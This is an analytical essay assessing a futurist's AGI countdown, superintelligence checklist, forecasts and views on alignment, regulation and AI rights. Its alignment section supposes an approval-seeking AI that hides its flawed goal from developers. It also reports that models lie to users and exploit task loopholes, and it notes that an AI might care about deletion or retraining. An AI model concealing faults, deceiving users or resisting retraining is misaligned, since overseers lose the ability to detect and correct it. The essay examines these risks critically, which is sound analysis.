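| Within "a few months", brain interfaces give instant access to any information | In March 2026 China approved the first implant for use outside trials, for people with paralysis |
| The days of sitting in a classroom "are over" | One million people taught by AI alone: partially achieved |
| Distributed income "is next" | A South Korean official proposed a national dividend in May 2026 |
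| "Perhaps soon", machines largely replace human labour | Some large companies have cut staff; jobs are not optional |
| AI resets mental wellness instantly | No mental health condition resolved |

Thompson set a separate deadline only for brain interfaces, and he missed it by a long way. He had promised interfaces that would put knowledge into the brain of anyone who wanted it. The field has made progress, and in September 2026 a man with motor neurone disease used a Neuralink implant to say "I love you" to his wife by imagining the words. But such implants carry signals out of the brain to replace lost speech or movement.

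His predictions about office work were more accurate. By November 2026 Claude was writing over 90% of the changes to Anthropic's core code, with human guidance. The roadmap also praised laboratories for being "extraordinarily and astonishingly open", about a year before most of them stopped publishing the sizes of their models.

### "AGI is here", October 2023

On 25 October 2023 Thompson put out another press release, *Artificial general intelligence is here* (2023), in which he says that the models of 2023 already exceed his standard for AGI, the average human. A few paragraphs later he puts his countdown to AGI at 55%, without explaining the difference.

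The countdown requires a body and the release doesn't, but that difference doesn't fully explain the missing 45 points. Over the next 14 months, Thompson gave many of them for exam scores, mathematics and video generation, the kinds of mental ability that the release treats as settled.

The release also overstates some of the original results. It puts GPT-4 in the top 0.1% on the Wechsler IQ test without mentioning that this was only the verbal part. It also reports that GPT-4 produced work at 140% of the consultants' quality in a Harvard experiment with 758 people at the Boston Consulting Group. In *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*, Thompson correctly says that consultants who *used* GPT-4 produced work of more than 40% higher quality than those who didn't, which is evidence that GPT-4 is a good tool.

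The best counterexample is SimpleBench, which is also in the log. It came out in October 2024 and consists of plain-text trick questions about everyday physical and social situations. Nine people with no special training averaged 83.7%. Every leading model scored lower until September 2026, when Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6%. If ordinary people could still beat the best models at a written test in mid-2026, the models of 2023 had not overtaken the average human in general.

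Thompson seems to have quietly dropped the claim. His log for October 2023 includes a statement by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president, that AGI had arrived, but not Thompson's own. In a 2025 newsletter he listed the release among his early warnings, under the title "Leaders guilty of negligence". When others said in 2026 that AGI had arrived, including Mark Gubrud, who says he invented the term, Thompson noted their views but did not change the countdown.

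### Readers' forecasts from the countdown

In 2023, three readers drew curves through Thompson's percentages to predict when his countdown would reach 100%. He posted the readers' forecasts on his page. GPT-4 produced two of them at the readers' request.

| Made | Reader | 100% expected | Actual reading then |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Dennis Xiloj, with GPT-4 | July 2025 | 94% |
| July 2023 | BeginningInfluence55 | October 2026 | 99% |
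| October 2023 | SecretMan | July 2026 | 98% |
| December 2023 | Dennis Xiloj, with GPT-4 | January 2025 | 88% |

All four forecasts were too early, by at least 22 months in the worst case. BeginningInfluence55's polynomial curve, which Thompson introduced as a "more conservative version", came closest. The December forecast did worst although it had the most data, probably because Thompson had just added eight points in a single month. The curves could only predict what Thompson would write next, since every value on them was his own judgment. A good fit would have shown that he was consistent, not that he was right about AGI.

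The technology blog Next Big Future and the YouTuber Wes Roth passed on his claims, bringing the countdown to people beyond his own readers.

### The singularity and the pace of discovery

The singularity usually means the point when AI improves itself so fast that people can no longer foresee what comes next. In his newsletter of 28 May 2025, Thompson wrote that it was "likely that we are already living through the early stages" of it. His reason was that language models were already making inventions and discoveries in laboratories around the world.

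He had little evidence at that point. He later published a list of 32 discoveries that AI made in 2025, and only four date from May or earlier: a paper that passed peer review, an exact solution to a model in physics, a method for designing learning algorithms and a new coolant. He dates 18 of the 32 to November and December. He also suggested that people were hiding AI's role and taking the credit, which made the claim very hard to disprove.

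But he saw where AI was heading sooner than most. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. By October the company had published more than 700 proofs. There is now also evidence of the self-improvement that the word "singularity" implies. METR, a group that measures AI abilities, assessed Anthropic in November 2026 and found that its models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. But METR saw only "signs of life" for AI contributing to training without human help, so even then no one could claim more than "early stages".

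Thompson's best case against the experts comes from mathematics. In June 2025 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said that AI would not win gold at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad because the models weren't good enough. Four weeks later, internal models from OpenAI and Google both reached gold-medal standard under the contestants' rules. Thompson had not forecast the result in his log, but he had been saying since January 2024 that crowd forecasts, which then put an olympiad gold in 2028, were too slow.

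Thompson had earlier been less fair to Tao. In 2023, Tao predicted that AI would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematics by 2026. That December, a Google DeepMind system found a new result on one of Tao's favourite problems, and Thompson treated the forecast as already out of date, though it now looks very good.

### Superintelligence before AGI

By Thompson's test, a model that scores above 50% on HLE and above 90% on GPQA is probably artificial superintelligence (ASI). Claude Opus 4.6 was the first to pass, in February 2026, with 53.1% and 91.3%. He called it an early ASI model, "though without continual learning".

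HLE has 2,500 questions by subject experts, with short answers that a computer can mark. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) said models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, but warned that a high score would not by itself suggest AGI, let alone anything beyond it. The exam covers closed academic questions, while an expert also has to decide which questions are worth asking and notice when a project is going wrong. The University of Sydney (2026) adds that developers tune their models for leaderboards, so part of any rise in scores may come from preparation for the test.

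The thresholds also conflict with Thompson's own estimates of how many of the official answers are sound. For HLE, he cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that published research supports 51.3% of the answers and contradicts 29.3%, with the rest open to argument. For GPQA, he puts the ceiling at about 80%. A model that passes his test has therefore agreed with some answers that he considers doubtful. The GPQA ceiling is probably too low for the cleaner subset of questions that laboratories usually report, but 50% on HLE is still an odd threshold for separating expert from superhuman performance.

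When Opus 4.6 passed, the countdown to AGI stood at 97%. By Thompson's measures, early superintelligence therefore arrived before AGI. This is possible because his AGI needs a body and his ASI doesn't, whereas most people take a superintelligence to be an AGI and more. When he introduced the checklist in November 2024, he expected AGI to come first, followed by a rapid leap to ASI.

Thompson's checklist and countdown do not fully agree about GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In the checklist he calls it "an early ASI system", but in the countdown he writes that it has ASI-level abilities "in narrow domains" and an uneven profile. The countdown entry is more accurate by his own standard, since his definition of ASI requires expert performance in practically any field and he has dismissed earlier systems as "narrow superintelligence only".

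### How he scores the checklist

Each of the 50 events on the checklist is green if achieved and orange if partially achieved. Only two are green: a major new mathematical proof and the resolution of a major conjecture, both because of the Erdős result.

Thompson uses orange far more freely. It stands for any documented progress, including funded programmes and "enabling work". In November 2025 the US president launched the Genesis Mission, a government programme for AI in science, and Thompson counted it towards 20 of the 50 events, including the terraforming of another planet. In October 2026 a software engineer used Claude to find a possible planet 218 light-years away, and Thompson logged this under the colonisation of the first planet beyond Earth. In a driving test, GPT-6 Astra steered a Toyota around traffic cones, covering 134.7 metres in 5 minutes 22 seconds, or about 1.5 kilometres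 an hour. Thompson counted the test towards a ban on human driving but gave it no points on the countdown.

In November 2026, Thompson logged a likely archaeological discovery by AI. Overnight, 48 AI agents had searched public laser scans of the Mexican jungle and picked out a hilltop with a plaza and an oval pyramid. Mexico's archaeology institute said it didn't know the site. But archaeologists had already mapped it in a 2025 paper. The agents had missed the paper, and the institute had not yet added it to its register. Thompson marked the entry as withdrawn and explained why, which is good practice.

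The withdrawal did not change the score, because the item, a first new discovery, was already orange and dozens of other entries support it. Thompson has been less strict elsewhere. In April 2026 he counted Medvi, a telehealth start-up, towards the item for an AI-run company worth a billion dollars, based on projected *sales* of $1.8 billion. The New York Times later corrected its story about the company, but Thompson kept the entry and wrote that "the facts remain".

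### What forecasters expect

Professional forecasters still treat AGI as a future event. In its 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, people with strong forecasting records and members of the public when AGI would arrive and what might enable or block it.

In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, was November 2030 for the first "general AI system" and September 2027 for a "weakly general" one, an easier standard. The median for the main question, on the first general system, which the user Anthony (2020) wrote, had been June 2033 in October 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found the same year in February 2026, with a 25% chance by 2029. The median then moved more than two years earlier in a few months. That supports Thompson's complaint that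 forecasters underestimate the pace of progress, but it doesn't support his claim that AGI had arrived in 2023.

The definitions differ on whether AGI must be a single system. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies Metaculus's criteria, requires "a single unified software system" that can reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine. The system must also be able to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, a physical test close to Thompson's furniture test. Thompson doesn't require a single system. In September 2026 he wrote that "demonstrated capability across systems is sufficient".

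This explains how he could write a month later that the last demonstration he needs "looks imminent", while the forecasters' median was four years away. A robot that assembles a chest of drawers would complete his countdown even if it could not hold a conversation, whereas Metaculus also requires the machine to pass the Turing test.

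## His views on AI safety, regulation and life after AGI

Thompson expects superintelligence to be very good for almost everyone. In July 2025 he asked readers to imagine life without the things they dislike and with much more of what they love. He wrote that only the roll-out was lagging and that they should be ready for it. He told them, "Don't waste time trying to find faults with superintelligence", because superintelligence would solve those faults almost immediately. In *Solace* (Thompson, 2025), he says that the American podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience* calls his work "hyper-optimistic", a label he repeats in his own biography.

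### The society he expects

Eleven of the 50 events on Thompson's checklist concern the economy and government. In them, AI-run companies become worth a billion and then a trillion dollars. A region and then a country give everyone a basic income, and jobs become optional for practically all humans. AI takes over the government of a region and a country, and later runs international affairs. Borders and crime disappear. Thompson links the end of crime to better mental health and the basic income.

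Thompson thinks utopia could arrive soon. *Dear Diary* (2025) is a note to himself in utopia, in perhaps 2028 or 2029. Before that he expects a "brief period of turmoil", as he calls it in *The sky is delivering* (2025), but he says little about how people would get through it.

In May 2024 he wrote a short story with the model Claude 3 Opus, *Who will pay them back?*, in which 26 people look back on hardships that AI has ended. Prisons are gone because offenders get "near-instant rehabilitation via brain-machine interface". This is much darker than a basic income that makes theft pointless, because whoever ran the interface could alter the mind of anyone a court had convicted. Thompson doesn't say whether an offender could refuse.

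He also readily interprets evidence about AI and government as good news. In October 2026 researchers used language models to find flaws in German law, such as regulations that may be void because they cite the wrong statute. The researchers warned that cheap legal reasoning could endanger legal systems, but Thompson logged their work as progress towards government by AI.

### $10,000 a day

In Thompson's thought experiment, everyone gets $10,000 a day, tax-free. Nobody can save it, invest it or give it away, and superintelligence has already solved every problem that charities work on. Prices have collapsed, so a loaf of bread costs about 2 cents, a hired car 50 cents an hour, a home $10 a week and a six-star overseas holiday $100 a day.

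Someone who leased a home, hired a car around the clock and stayed on holiday all year would spend about $113 a day, and could not use the other 99% of the money. If a loaf costs $3 today, the allowance would buy $1.5 million worth of bread a day. In *AI-enabled growth could push universal basic income to $10,000 a month*, midian182 reports a former OpenAI researcher's much smaller figure, which is still far above most basic income proposals.

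So money would hardly matter for anything that robots can supply, but it would still matter for things nobody can make more of, such as a house on a particular beach. If a thousand people want that house, none of them can bid more than $10,000 a day, because they all have the same allowance and no savings. If several bid the maximum, somebody has to hold a lottery or decide who gets it. In Thompson's future the AI government would presumably do this, which would give it a great deal of power over the things people still compete for.

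The experiment is a good prompt for his questions about how to spend a typical day and what a meaningful life would look like. But he assumes that everyone gets an equal share. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that powerful people have less incentive to care about everyone else once AI can do the work, a problem that abundance alone doesn't remove.

### How he is preparing

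In *How I’m preparing for AGI and ASI* (2024), Thompson says there is not much to do except wait. He exercises, spends time with friends and family, and enjoys hobbies such as archery. He wants to live in a region that will get new technology early. He also wants to keep up with AI, and recommends his newsletter for this. He refuses to buy property because he thinks paying for a house will soon look "absurd".

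Thompson says none of this is advice for anyone else. Most of it would do people good even if AGI never came. Avoiding property is the risky part, because someone who rents while waiting for $10-a-week housing could lose a lot if that housing takes thirty years to arrive. He had decided against buying a house more than a decade earlier, for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Are smarter minds kinder?

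Thompson is optimistic mainly because he believes intelligence and goodness go together. *Solace* begins with gifted children. In Lewis Terman's 1920s study of more than 1,500 of them, nine-year-olds scored like typical fourteen-year-olds on tests of trustworthiness and moral stability. Thompson then turns to the Defining Issues Test, which presents moral dilemmas and measures how far people rely on general principles to resolve them. The Australian researcher Miraca Gross gave it to exceptionally gifted children, and Microsoft researchers later gave it to language models.

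| Test-taker | IQ, as Thompson gives it | Ethics score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 155 | 55.68 |
| Gifted child, "Jonathon" | 170 | 50 |
| Gifted child, "Fred" | 163 | 48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 147 | 47.41 |
| University average | 115 | 44.1 |
| GPT-3 | 115 | 29.84 |
| High-school average | 100 | 28.7 |

The figures fit his claim less well than he suggests. GPT-3 and the average university student have the same IQ in his table, but their ethics scores are 14 points apart. He also says that GPT-3 did no better than chance, although it beat the high-school average. The test only measures how well someone reasons about right and wrong, so a model trained on a lot of moral philosophy should do well on it regardless of how it behaves.

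Thompson discusses one exception, Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had an IQ of 167. He blames a traumatic hospital stay in infancy, and argues that language models are likely to stay kind because they don't suffer as humans do. But if one bad experience can outweigh an IQ of 167, goodness depends on a mind's history as well as its intelligence, and a model's history is its training. Thompson partly accepts this, since he traces Claude's ethics to its training text and to the written principles that Anthropic trained it on, which draw on the UN's human rights declaration and Apple's terms of service. In a 2025 prompt for an imagined superintelligence, he told it to obey Asimov's laws of robotics.

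### Alignment

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. In *AI Alignment*, Thompson (2023) calls it a "super wicked problem", one where knowledge is incomplete, many people disagree, a solution is expensive, and the problem is connected to other problems. It also has a deadline, nobody is in charge, and the people trying to solve it are also causing it. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* also treats AI safety as a wicked problem, and concludes that keeping AI aligned will take continuous work. That conclusion seems right, and it is hard to reconcile with Thompson's promise that the faults will vanish almost immediately.

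Thompson is more specific about his objections to the usual method, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. He calls this "a fool's errand" because "no human is smart enough to guide superintelligence". He also quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who compares the method to painting a rusty car. Hinton worries that the car is still unsafe under the paint, and he wants guarantees. Most of Thompson's own examples, however, are about lost quality. GPT-4's result on an economics exam fell by 14.7% after this training, and ChatGPT rhymed too much and refused too often.

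He mentions that an AI could do the rating instead, but he sets out no method of his own. He also does not estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

### Would a superintelligence fix its own faults?

Whether an AI system has a reason to correct its own faults depends on the fault. It has a reason to correct mistakes in arithmetic, because they get in the way of almost any goal. A wrong goal is different. Suppose training on human ratings produces a system that aims for approval more than truthfulness. A smarter version would understand that its developers had intended it to be honest. But becoming honest would reduce the approval it gets, so it would have no reason to change and a good reason to hide the problem.

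In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain why developers can't simply rule this out. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the risk of extinction. An automated process sets a model's parameters, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a particular goal. Developers also can't be sure how a model will act in situations unlike its training. Models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite developers' efforts to prevent this.

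Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. In a 2023 survey of researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything. These estimates are judgments, and there are no past superintelligences to check them against. Still, Thompson's only argument for a much lower number is that intelligence and kindness are linked.

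Petersen (2016) offers a better argument that Thompson could use. *Superintelligence as superethical* replies to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who held that a superintelligence need not share human values. Petersen argues that a system with complicated goals would have to learn them, and so would have to reason about what its goals should be. Such reasoning could lead it to take other people's goals into account. This is a real possibility for a system that is still unsure what its goals should be, but the argument doesn't help much with one that has already settled on the wrong goals.

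Thompson could also argue that the repairs will come earlier. A decent, moderately capable AI could help researchers find the faults in its successor, and so on up to superintelligence. I think this is his strongest reply, because only the early systems need to be trustworthy, and people can still test and correct those. But people would have to look hard for faults, and he told his readers not to bother doing that. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* rejects the idea that an "AI scientist" will solve the problem, though it also argues that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence.

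A superintelligence that obeyed people perfectly would still be dangerous. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the main problem is the power superintelligence gives people, including the power to make dangerous technologies. Thompson might answer that a kind superintelligence would refuse to help, but then people would not fully control it.

### What he asks of governments

Since 2021, Thompson has called on governments to prepare for AI, but he has hardly ever asked them to restrict it. In *AI fire alarm*, he urged intergovernmental organisations to give guidance on the ethics of AI and its "enormous opportunities". The 2023 release accusing leaders of negligence was part of the same campaign.

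His most detailed proposals are in a submission to the United Nations, *Artificial intelligence is advancing the achievement of the UN SDGs* (Thompson and Gambhir, 2022). The SDGs are the UN's development goals for 2030. The submission mentions spam, false information and job losses, but its stated aim is to "encourage the acceleration of AI technology". Six of its seven recommendations call for promoting AI, distributing it fairly or tying it to the goals. The seventh, marking AI-generated content, is the only one that would put a new duty on developers, and Thompson and Gambhir expected it to matter less as people merged with AI.

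He now describes this record in stronger terms. In 2025 he listed the submission among his "warnings". *The sky is massive* (2026) opens with a passage from his own *Pre-ASI Society*, a mock encyclopedia article from the future. In that passage, observers send "formal warnings to international bodies" and independent estimates put the probability of AGI above 80% by 2024. The figure probably refers to his countdown, which is his own estimate and not a probability.

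But he asked for guidance early. According to The Millennium Project, an expert panel has since sent recommendations on governing AGI to the president of the UN General Assembly. UNRIC's *Library Backgrounder Artificial Intelligence* lists a UN scientific panel's September 2026 brief on misaligned agents and the risk of losing human control.

Scher and colleagues go much further, proposing that the United States and China lead a global ban on training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used more than that. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and anyone with more than about $500,000 worth of AI chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility. They concede that their plan would give up some of AI's benefits and create openings for authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it doesn't exist.

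Thompson makes fun of such calls by replacing "AI" with more flattering words, as in "We should pause humanity's evolution." The joke works only if one knows that AI will turn out well. He also likes a remark by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that ethical debates are "like stones in a stream" and have never held up a technology for a week. Thompson's own writing contains counterexamples. He says European countries have banned many of the latest models, and he takes this into account when planning where to live. In his log for November 2026, he records that Anthropic deliberately limited its newest model's ability to speed up AI development.

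### Rights for AI

Thompson wants protection for AI systems themselves. *The Declaration on AI Consciousness & the Bill of Rights for AI* (2024) consists of two short documents that he drafted with Claude 3 Opus. The first adapts the 2012 Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness, in which scientists argued that many animals have what consciousness requires. Thompson gave Claude the 2012 text to rewrite for AI.

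The AI version claims that a system may have feelings without a neocortex, the outer part of a mammal's brain, and that AI systems may have the structures needed for consciousness. The first claim is reasonable, but it only removes one objection to AI consciousness. For the second, the 2012 declaration cited brain circuits and sleep patterns that birds share with mammals. The AI version makes the same argument without such evidence. It cites no experiments, and it refers to "cyclic inactivity patterns" in AI systems, although language models don't sleep. It also attributes "near human-like levels of consciousness" to frontier models, although Thompson writes on the same page that the documents probably don't apply to any model yet.

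Claude wrote most of the bill of rights, which takes its inspiration from one for gifted children. The ten rights are:

- recognition as "an autonomous, sentient being";
- transparency about its training data, design and purpose;
- freedom to express ideas and disagree respectfully;
- acknowledgement of its complexity;
- room to grow and learn;
- respectful treatment;
- credit for its contributions;
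- challenging work;
- freedom from pressure to violate its ethics;
- freedom to pursue its own interests.

A bright child bored at school would want most of these. An AI system might care more about deletion or unwanted retraining, which the bill doesn't mention. The fact that Claude wrote the bill isn't evidence of what Claude wants either, since Thompson asked for it and training shapes how models talk about themselves. For *A Universal Declaration of AI Rights*, Tomlinson and Torrance (2026) at least asked several models and had them agree on a joint list.

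Thompson took up the subject earlier than many people. Anthropic hired a researcher on AI welfare later in 2024, and in 2025 it let Claude end distressing conversations. He lists such steps under a heading about how long others took to "recognize AI consciousness", but they were precautions in case AI is conscious. Opposition to legal personhood for AI has also grown. *The Vatican, AI legal personhood and Claude’s constitution* reports that the historian Yuval Harari wants a global ban on it, and that a coalition including labour unions and faith groups has also rejected it.

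The Declaration also undermines part of *Solace*. To explain why AI won't turn out like Kaczynski, Thompson cites Hinton's view that models don't feel pain as people do. But the Declaration opens with Hinton saying that models could well feel frustration and anger. If they can, then by Thompson's account of Kaczynski, bad treatment might make a very intelligent system dangerous.
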